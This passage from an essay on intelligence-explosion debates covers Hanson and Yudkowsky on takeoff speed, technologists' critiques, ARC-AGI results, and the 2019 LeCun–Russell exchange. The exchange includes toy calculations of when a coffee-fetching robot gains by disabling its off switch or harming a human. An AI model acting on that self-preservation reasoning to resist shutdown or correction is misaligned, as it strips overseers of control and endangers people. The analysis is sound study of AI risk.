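An insight makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. This part of the argument bears on concentration because Yudkowsky thought that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them. The reactor story gives his argument less support. A reader who commented on the post pointed out that Fermi had calculated in advance where the threshold lay, and Yudkowsky had no such calculation. The story shows that thresholds exist in nature, which Hanson had never denied.

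Hanson thought ability consists mostly of content, meaning a great many useful facts, skills and specialized components, which many firms would build and trade. If so, no single insight would advance a project very much. Yudkowsky pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a case where a better design had made a large difference. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture.

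In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a narrower question in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Afterwards Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking were. This was a crux, meaning that anyone who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question, but neither man changed his view.

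### The growth equation

A simple equation expresses the disagreement about speed. Let I be the ability of an AI system, in multiples of its ability when it starts to improve itself. Then:

dI/dt = cI^k

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The constant c sets the initial pace, and k measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year, so c is 0.1.

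| k | Ability after t years | Length of the first three doublings | Ability after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years | 4 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years each | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years | None: infinite at year 10 |

When k is below 1, the system keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the doublings shorten so fast that ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nothing physical does that, so in practice some limit would intervene, but the system might be far beyond human control by then. (Fermi's threshold is also at 1, but his number measures something else. Below it a chain reaction dies out, whereas an AI with k below 1 still improves.)

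As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky argued that AI would rapidly speed up its own development. He reasoned that if computing speed doubles every two years, and human-level AI then takes over the research, the first doubling will take two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months, so the series will end within four years. By 2008 he had disowned the argument. He no longer trusted extrapolations of Moore's law, and he expected better software to matter more than better hardware.

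Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which MIRI printed in the same book as the debate, treats the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. In the equation, this is largely a question about k. Nobody knows the value of k, and it is hard to measure for at least three reasons.

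Values of k just below and just above the threshold of 1 produce similar growth for a long time. From the same start, ability after 20 years is 6.2 if k is 0.9 and 9.3 if k is 1.1, and an observer with noisy data could easily fail to tell these apart. After 90 years, ability is about 600 if k is 0.9 and ten billion if k is 1.1.

Researchers also have no agreed scale for measuring AI ability. If scores on one test grow exponentially, their logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a researcher who reports the logarithm will find no acceleration.

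Even the history of the economy, where output can be measured, can be read in two ways. Hanson's modes amount to k = 1 with occasional jumps in c. Paul Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. A single process with k above 1 would produce a similar series without any separate revolutions. However, the next doubling took 20 years and the one after has taken longer, so the acceleration stopped around 1975.

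Finally, the equation describes a single system, but Hanson asked how one system would fare against the rest of the world. Suppose the rest of the world starts with a thousand times the project's ability, pools its work, and has the same c and k. If k is 1, the ratio stays at a thousand to one. If k is 2, the world pulls further ahead, because its greater ability grows at a higher percentage rate. Strong feedback alone therefore does not let a small project win. The project also needs an advantage that others cannot copy, which leads back to Hanson's question about insights.

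### Bostrom's book, AlphaGo Zero and Christiano

In 2014 Hanson criticized Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which treated a takeoff lasting between minutes and years as more likely than a slower one, and suggested that a single project would probably end up ahead of the others. Hanson complained that Bostrom assumed this was likely enough to deserve 300 pages. Hanson argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to write better software, and he asked what would let one project improve its software faster than everyone else combined. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's work, but it would also deprive the project of the revenue it needed to grow.

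Hanson compared believing that AI could improve itself suddenly to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, then picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He made an exception for emulations, which are software copies of human brains, because an emulation that almost works is of little use, so the last step could bring a sudden gain.

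In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned only by playing against itself and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson. He argued that the program played better because it discarded the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying components from anybody. He admitted that he would not have predicted the first AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress, but only because progress had departed even further from Hanson's view than he had expected.

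Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had never claimed that people had found all such tools, only that broad ability would also need a great mass of detail. He seems right that a single program for a single game could not settle much. Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily check whether it has won, unlike in running a company or a research laboratory. But calling AlphaGo Zero one more tool somewhat understates what Yudkowsky had shown, which is that a lot of accumulated human content can be dispensable, at least in one domain.

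Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021 was in some ways the better test, because Christiano is also worried about AI. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars and most other important technologies, which started out poor and improved as investment grew. Yudkowsky expected it to develop more like nuclear weapons. He did not think 95% of the technology for an artificial organism would produce 95%, or even 10%, of the effect of having one.

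Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to stating exactly where they differed. Both accepted that an AI capable of an intelligence explosion in two years would come before one capable of it in two hours. Christiano thought the slower one would come years earlier, so the world would change greatly and visibly before the faster one arrived. Yudkowsky thought the gap could be very short, as he believed the step from other primates to humans had been. Christiano also expected humans and AI together to outpace AI alone for some time, because each would be better at some of the work.

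Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AlphaGo had shown. Christiano eventually estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, twice his first guess. He said this was because few people had previously invested much in computer Go. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept treating such cases as evidence for his own view without naming future events on which their predictions differed. The complaint was reasonable, since critics can check almost nothing beforehand if a theory forecasts a break only at the very end.

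Like Carlsmith, Christiano thought the danger from misaligned AI hardly depends on the speed of takeoff, but he added that a fast takeoff makes early preparation more useful.

In a comment from the same month, Yudkowsky conceded that during the 2010s deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the part of his view he feels sure of. But it also counts against the mechanism he had proposed, recursive self-improvement, which had little to do with this progress. The systems became more general because people gave them more data and computing power.

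### AI research by AI, and how the predictions fared

By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it, and in that sense recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company said Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

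These figures come from companies with a stake in them, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. They also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If a quarter of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster. For research to go twice as fast, half the work would have to take no time. In a system card, the safety document that comes with a model, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in September 2026.

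An outside test suggests that research judgment is one of the remaining bottlenecks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. If research judgment improves as quickly as coding did, this bottleneck could disappear soon. So far, though, the evidence looks more like Christiano's picture of humans and AI working together than like either side's position in the 2008 debate.

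Hanson's predictions about how concentrated AI ability would become have held up well. No project has outgrown the rest of the world, and the leaders have stayed close. When the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis updated its index of model ability in September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied. Information leaks between laboratories, as he said it would, and training needs far more money than a small team could raise. He was still defending his general position against Liron Shapira in 2024.

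Hanson's predictions about the route to human-level AI have held up badly, and his predictions about timing probably have too. In 2008 he guessed that brain emulation would come before hand-coded AI, but no one has yet emulated a human brain. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. He also underrated general architectures. In 2017 he said the best evidence on this would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be. The language models that now write code and answer legal questions use one fairly simple design for everything. They contain an enormous amount of content, as he expected, but they learned it from human writing instead of needing a market of specialized firms to supply it piece by piece.

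Yudkowsky was right that a general method could quickly overtake hand-built expertise in many fields at once. He was wrong to expect programmers to get there mainly through deep insights into intelligence, since they succeeded with huge amounts of computing power and systems they still understand poorly. His central forecast, that an AI able to do AI theory by itself would quickly surpass everyone else, remains untested because no such system exists yet. If he is right, each round of improvement should start to take less time than the one before, even after accounting for extra money and chips.

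## Whether intelligence is the kind of thing that can explode: technologists' critiques, 2016–2017

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast AI ability would grow and who would end up with it, but both assumed it could grow a great deal. In 2016 and 2017 four technologists questioned that assumption. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of "The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October. The following April Kelly (2017), the technology writer who had joined the *Edge* discussion, published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". In October 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed common forecasting errors in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

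François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, wrote "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in late 2017. The first replies misquoted the title, replacing "implausibility" with "impossibility". Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The critics often moved between the claim that machines could outclass humans and the claim that machine ability could grow without limit, or explode. Premise 1 requires only the first. Many enthusiasts also believe the second, but the argument for existential risk does not depend on it.

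### Many dimensions and no single scale

Kelly thinks it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans", because intelligence is not one quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He expects engineers to create many new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things and worse at others. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

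*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that it can still be compared meaningfully. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is better at it than the reply's author because they are better at every one of these skills. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better in every dimension, and it would probably surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another.

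A reader objected that we know which skills make a center fielder but not which ones make up intelligence. That makes it hard to tell when a machine has surpassed us, but it doesn't prevent a machine from doing so. A machine also doesn't have to surpass us at every skill to be dangerous. People are worse than squirrels at remembering where acorns are, yet a property developer's decision can determine whether the squirrels in a wood survive.

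Kelly also argues that trade-offs prevent any design from being the best at everything, so specialized minds will always outperform a general-purpose one. This is true for a fixed budget, but a designer with a thousand times more computing power can improve many abilities at once. Language models have since replaced many specialized programs, which is a clear counterexample to the strong form of his claim.

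Chollet made a more technical argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence, like an octopus's, is specialized for the life of its own species.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and we don't live in one of those. He illustrated this with coins. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for that coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts without any such knowledge. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance that the next flip is heads at:

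(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 73 heads and 27 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 72.5% chance of heads, nearly matching the specialized rule's 73%. For a coin that has landed heads 7 times in 100, it gives 7.8%, while the specialized rule still gives 73%. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails strictly alternated. If a coin is fair and its flips have no pattern, the extra generality doesn't help, but it makes predictions only slightly worse.

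Yudkowsky refutes the argument based on the theorem. The theorem allows humans to solve far more problems than octopuses can, so it also allows machines to solve far more than humans can.

Kelly's remaining argument is that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and humans might already be at it. Cegłowski is also a skeptic, but he gives a reason to doubt this when he sets out the case he means to attack. He says that before industry, a cheetah might have seemed as fast as anything could be, but only because evolution had no direct way to produce a motorcycle. He grants that no known physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that the limit might be twice as high or sixty thousand times as high.

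Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that intelligence is safe because it is limited. He compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still hot enough that a fireproof suit would not protect anyone nearby. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes the same point in reply to another critic, arguing that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. Kelly's argument therefore works only against people who expect limitless intelligence, unless he can show that the limit is close to human level.

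Brooks had a better objection to claims that AI would have unlimited power. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not tell it from magic and so could not guess its limits. Newton might suppose it would run forever without charging, or could turn lead into gold. Brooks said people often told him he did not understand how powerful human-level AI would be, and he rightly objected that this is not an argument.

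Yudkowsky tells a similar story for the opposite purpose. Someone from 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. The two stories are compatible. If we can't foresee what a much more intelligent machine would do, we have little basis for confident claims about what it could or could not do.

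### A body, a culture and a situation

Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an upbringing and a civilization. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, he wrote, and children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

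Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs experience, but saw no reason it should need a lot. People have learned to fly aircraft, which evolution did not prepare them for, and he saw no problem if an AI took three days to master an octopus's body. As for the feral children, he argued that children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without them. The absence of such brains is therefore poor evidence that engineers couldn't build one.

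Chollet next observed that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have roughly the same size and design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a brain a hundred times larger, or a million times faster, could do. The same reasoning about the cleverest chimpanzees would imply that no primate could reach the Moon. The chimpanzee comparison is a weak basis for forecasting, for the reasons Carlsmith gave, but it works here because Yudkowsky needs only one case in which Chollet's inference fails.

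Cegłowski argued that intelligence is limited without a body. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat, but he could not have talked it into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would also have only words to work with. He added that even armed groups of humans can lose to animals, as Australian soldiers did when they tried to massacre emus in the 1930s.

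MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that software with an internet connection can trade stocks, rent computers and hire people, including someone to put the cat in its carrier. It adds that people are easier to influence through text than cats are. It also argues that the emus won only an early round, because humans improve their methods, as they did with rats when they moved from clubs to poison and birth control. MIRI's argument is stronger than Cegłowski's here, although examples of humans outwitting pests do not show how a contest between an AI and humans would go.

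Cegłowski also argued that an AI would need a long childhood because it would have to learn from people at human speed. MIRI answered by comparing one doctor's experience with that of Britain's National Health Service. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years handles about 100,000 patient visits, which the NHS handles in about 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of NHS records would therefore have the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of medical experience. This is a good answer for fields in which people have already recorded the experience, but it is weaker for fields without such records.

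Cegłowski and Chollet both stressed that civilizations, not lone geniuses, produce technology. Cegłowski wrote that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, and Chollet thought that no single AI could build one better than itself, just as no single person can. MIRI replied that a server full of AI systems would be more like a village than a castaway. The systems could start from everything humans have written down, share each new skill immediately and copy themselves whenever they acquired more hardware.

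Yudkowsky argued that large groups of people combine their intelligence inefficiently, citing a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. But Kasparov had learned from the games of earlier masters. The match shows that one mind that has absorbed a culture can beat a crowd that shares it, but not that a mind could do without culture. The first point is enough to answer Chollet if an AI can absorb human culture.

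Kelly makes the most serious version of this argument. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary experiments have not been done. Experiments on cells take time, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and scientists have to check those omissions against the real thing. Kelly thinks inventing better minds would also take experiments and trial and error.

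Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, and had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments, AI research might go only fifty times faster. That implies that faster thought could not speed up about 2% of the work, compared with 10% in Häggström's example. Kelly's objection is strong against an overnight explosion, but it gives no reason to think machines will not outclass us. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

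### Steady progress

Chollet also argued that history offers many examples of self-improving systems, whose output helps them produce more. Better robots make better robots, larger empires can raise larger armies, and science produces instruments for more science. In his view, none of these systems explodes, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or rivals push back. He thought physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that medicine had improved at a steady pace for decades. He concluded that recursive improvement tends to be linear or to level off.

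Yudkowsky objected to Chollet's claim that no complex real system grows exponentially, since world output has done so. He is right, but growth at a constant percentage rate is not an explosion (it is the case k = 1 in the growth equation). He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn the field from scratch, whereas one AI system could copy what another knows. The second explanation is stronger because machines would not share that bottleneck.

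The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given anyone great influence, and he disliked talk of computers as a new species. But he thought science had been accelerating, because each advance supplies tools for the next. He also saw a real chance that humans would create a technology that destroys them, and thought this could be explained without the idea of superintelligence.

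Chollet and Barak could disagree about the same century of science because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics. But even if Chollet is right, steady progress can still pass the human level and continue. For example, when Kelly wrote to Kurzweil asking for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it rises one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computing power and complexity. Kelly rightly remarked that this is almost the opposite of an explosion, but Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029.

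Brooks warned that exponential trends can also stop. The music storage on an iPod costing up to $400 went from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. People had enough room for their music, so manufacturers had no reason to keep going. The example is a good warning against assuming that trends will continue, but it is hard to imagine customers deciding that they have enough intelligence, as they did with music storage. Brooks also called the success of deep learning an isolated event, which now looks wrong.

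Cegłowski was more accurate about where progress would come from. He said AI was succeeding because companies trained fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, and he saw nothing inside these networks that a machine could keep adjusting to improve itself. The record since 2008 shows that data and computing power did drive the advances that followed. He was wrong only if he thought such systems would stay narrow.

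Brooks expected people to have time to adapt in any case, because he thought less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any malevolent superintelligence, and merely annoying ones before those. This is an objection to the claim that the danger would arrive suddenly. It is a reason to worry less about the danger itself only if the faults in weak systems resemble those in strong ones and people correct them in time.

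### Cegłowski's outside arguments

Cegłowski called his arguments about cats and emus "inside" arguments, because they concern whether the claim is true. One of these arguments was that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming perfect ethics into a machine that rewrites itself. This argument supports his opponents. MIRI agreed with it and took it as a reason to give AI systems limited tasks and make them easy to correct.

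His "outside" arguments concern what sort of people hold the belief and what it does to them. He said that if visitors in robes tell you a UFO is coming, you should doubt them even if you can't fault their reasoning. Like Lanier, he compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, including its appeals for money. He thought the belief encouraged grandiosity, since nothing else matters if trillions of future lives are at stake. He also thought some of Silicon Valley's leaders had begun to imitate the scheming machine they feared, and cited Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Meanwhile, he said, the industry was neglecting the problem of the surveillance system it was building.

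MIRI replied that such arguments work equally well against true beliefs and false ones. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost.

People who can judge the reasons for a belief can therefore set such arguments aside, and Lanier's too, but Cegłowski was also speaking to people who can't judge those reasons. He described himself as very easy to persuade, and someone like that has good reason to distrust a clever argument for a strange conclusion. His remarks about Altman and surveillance are claims about Silicon Valley that could be true whether or not superintelligence is possible.

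Cegłowski's opening story doesn't fit his method very well. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea sounded absurd, and they dealt with it by calculating. Cegłowski argues that AI is different because physicists understood nuclear reactions, whereas our understanding of the mind is like seventeenth-century alchemy. If he is right, nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of safety as well as of doom.

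Kelly's conclusion was more cautious than his title. He put the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero, compared it to an asteroid strike, and supported work on making AI friendly. MIRI listed five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make it more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that AI could improve itself with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Unlike the religious comparison, the arguments about childhood, experiments and bottlenecks bear directly on that belief.

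### The ARC-AGI tests and what the critics say now

In 2017 Chollet wrote that every AI system was extremely specialized. His tests are among the best evidence on whether this is still true. ARC-AGI-1, which he introduced in 2019, is a set of colored-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, skill at a familiar task should not be enough to solve them.

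The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Chollet had called the test the simplest possible assessment of the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, in a 2025 remark reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog. He said that passing shows only that a system has at least some of this ability, although failing shows that it has almost none.

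ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is harder. It places the system in interactive environments, and the system must work out by trial and error how they work. People can solve all the environments. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model initially scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differed because the tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier results. OpenAI described the test as saturated, but the foundation said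 it was not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

The scores are strong evidence against the claim that AI must remain specialized, at least for problems of this kind. They do not show that a machine can surpass people, because people can already solve every environment. They also do not show an intelligence explosion, since a model can learn an unfamiliar game without being able to design a better model. The gap between the two harnesses somewhat supports Chollet's view that ability depends on the whole system around a brain. But engineers can improve that system too, and here they did without changing the model.

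Brooks has made his skepticism unusually easy to check by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every year until 2050 (Brooks 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*). In 2017 he repeated his objection about photo-labeling programs, using the example of one that recognizes people playing Frisbee but cannot answer questions about a Frisbee's shape. Language models now answer such questions easily.

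Brooks's doubts about speed have lasted longer. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes him as saying that we are not about to eliminate coding as a job, or replace scientists with AI programs, the world's drivers with automated ones, or manual workers with humanoid robots. At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code, but the company still employs programmers to direct it. That fits what Brooks said about jobs, though it is a much larger change than readers of his 2017 essay would have expected.

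## Whether a goal gives a machine reason to resist being switched off: LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio, 2019

A machine could be more capable than people and still leave them alone, so the argument for existential risk also has to explain why it would act against them. Premise 4 offers the explanation that most goals would give a machine reason to resist correction. In autumn 2019 several prominent AI researchers debated this premise on Facebook, under a link to an article that dismissed the danger.

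Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means of achieving goals, like horns or claws, and does not create the goals themselves. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, but AI systems never went through that process, so LeCun and Zador expected them to serve whatever goals people set.

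That last step is weak, because evolution may not be the only way a machine could get a drive to survive. The article also left out instrumental convergence, the usual argument for premise 4, which does not depend on instincts. The first commenter, Elliot Olds, complained that he had never seen LeCun address it. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

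### Russell's robot

In the thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell modelled the question as a toy Markov decision problem, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, though the agent has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He thought nobody could rebut this because it was simple mathematics.

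Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − p on average, while pressing the button first is worth 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a billion.

Russell is right about the problem he defined, but his result holds only if pressing the button carries no penalty, always works, and affects nothing else in the objective.

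### LeCun's and Zador's answers

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun gave five answers.

One argument was that the robot has no reason to survive once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. That is true for a single cup, but a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied loses every future cup if someone switches it off for good. With 10,000 cups still to come and p at 1%, pressing the button gains 100 cups on average.

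LeCun mainly answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He later compared this to building cars without brakes. In the toy problem, a safeguard is a penalty, L, for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − L, which is more than 1 − p only if p is greater than L. Since p can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 removes the incentive. This fully answers Russell's example with one cup and one button.

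However, a penalty covers only what its designers describe. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the human out, and nobody thought to penalize that, locking the door is worth 1 and even a tiny p again gives the robot reason to do it. Richard Mallah argued in the thread that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. The penalty also has to grow with the stakes. For the robot with 10,000 cups to come, it would have to exceed 100.

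LeCun also said that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved. This is sensible, but premise 4 covers changes to a machine's goal as well as shutdown, so LeCun can't assume that the machine will leave this mechanism working.

LeCun's remaining answers were about whether a dangerous machine could be defeated. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses, which have no intelligence. He added that a machine built solely to neutralize it would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. That generalization has held up as poorly as Kelly's similar claim about specialized minds. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that armed defensive robots could have faulty objectives too. LeCun replied that such robots would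 be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems only.

Zador asked why attacking the human would be the robot's best plan, since people might retaliate or build protector robots. He said a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could instead put an impenetrable shield around its off switch and hurt nobody. He compared the killer robot's plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural solution. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he himself wants to avoid.

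Zador did change the problem, but real robots may face something closer to his version. The table shows how several changes affect the calculation. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − p in every row.

| Change to the problem | Value of disabling the switch | Disabling is better when |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | p > 0 |
| Disabling costs c in effort or energy | 1 − c | p > c |
| Disabling delays the coffee by d minutes, and it loses 1% of its value each minute | 0.99^d | p > 1 − 0.99^d |
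| The attempt fails with chance f, and the human then switches the robot off | 1 − f | p > f |
| The objective includes a penalty L for disabling | 1 − L | p > L |

"However small" is therefore wrong if disabling has any downside. If it takes five minutes, p has to exceed 4.9% for disabling to be worthwhile. A robot whose attempt would fail 10% of the time has no reason to resist a human who has a 5% chance of switching it off.

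But a more capable machine would work faster, spend less effort and fail less often. If the chance of failure drops from 10% to 1%, disabling becomes the better plan against the same human. Zador's objection therefore applies mainly to clumsy robots, while Russell was worried about superintelligent ones. The size of the penalty, by contrast, depends on the designers rather than the robot's skill. LeCun was right to rely mainly on safeguards in the objective, although a more capable robot would also find more ways around them.

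### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell wanted researchers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are uncertain about what people value. He did not expect anyone to work out the right objective in advance and install it.

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through a crowded corridor. It estimates an 80% chance that people will value the result at 1 and a 20% chance that they will value it at −2 because somebody gets burned. Disabling its off switch and taking the shortcut is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. Suppose also that people know which case they are in and switch the robot off only in the bad one, which has a value of 0. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot does better with a working off switch because the switch prevents outcomes that the robot itself counts as bad.

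This reverses Russell's original result, in which the human's decision carried no information about whether the coffee was a good idea. But it holds only if people are fairly reliable and the robot stays uncertain. If people also stop the robot by mistake in more than half of the good cases, disabling the switch becomes better again. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the shortcut is fine, disabling the switch is worth 0.97, and mistakes in just over 2% of the good cases are enough to make it the better choice.

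The essay *Fetch The Coffee!* uses a similar idea to make a better case for LeCun than he made himself. It says that Russell's example treats two different machines as one. The first is a simple device that carries out a coffee program, for which killing a human is just "Button A". The second understands English and can handle requests that nobody trained it for. It has to work out for itself that the coffee should not arrive frozen, that a downloaded picture of a cup doesn't count, and that the route shouldn't go through Timbuktu. It would be odd for a machine that got all this right to count a delivery that killed someone as a success. Some safeguards might therefore come with general intelligence, without anyone having to build them in.

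A commenter objected that such a machine's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, defined as well as its designers had managed. It could understand perfectly what a request for coffee means and still breed creatures that make very easy requests. The example is far-fetched, but the distinction between a machine's understanding and its goals is sound. Understanding what people mean is a skill, and by the orthogonality thesis a machine could use it for almost any goal. Russell had suggested that the danger from a general-purpose machine follows trivially from the toy problem, and the essay does show that it does not.

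### Feeds, fossil fuels and what remained in dispute

Another participant, Francesca Rossi, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, and gave social media feeds that maximize clicks as one example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate.

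Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to an extremely powerful platform that reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and taken measures. The example counts against LeCun's claim that only the stupid would give a powerful machine a bad objective. But people also corrected the problem successfully, and the dispute was about whether correction might fail.

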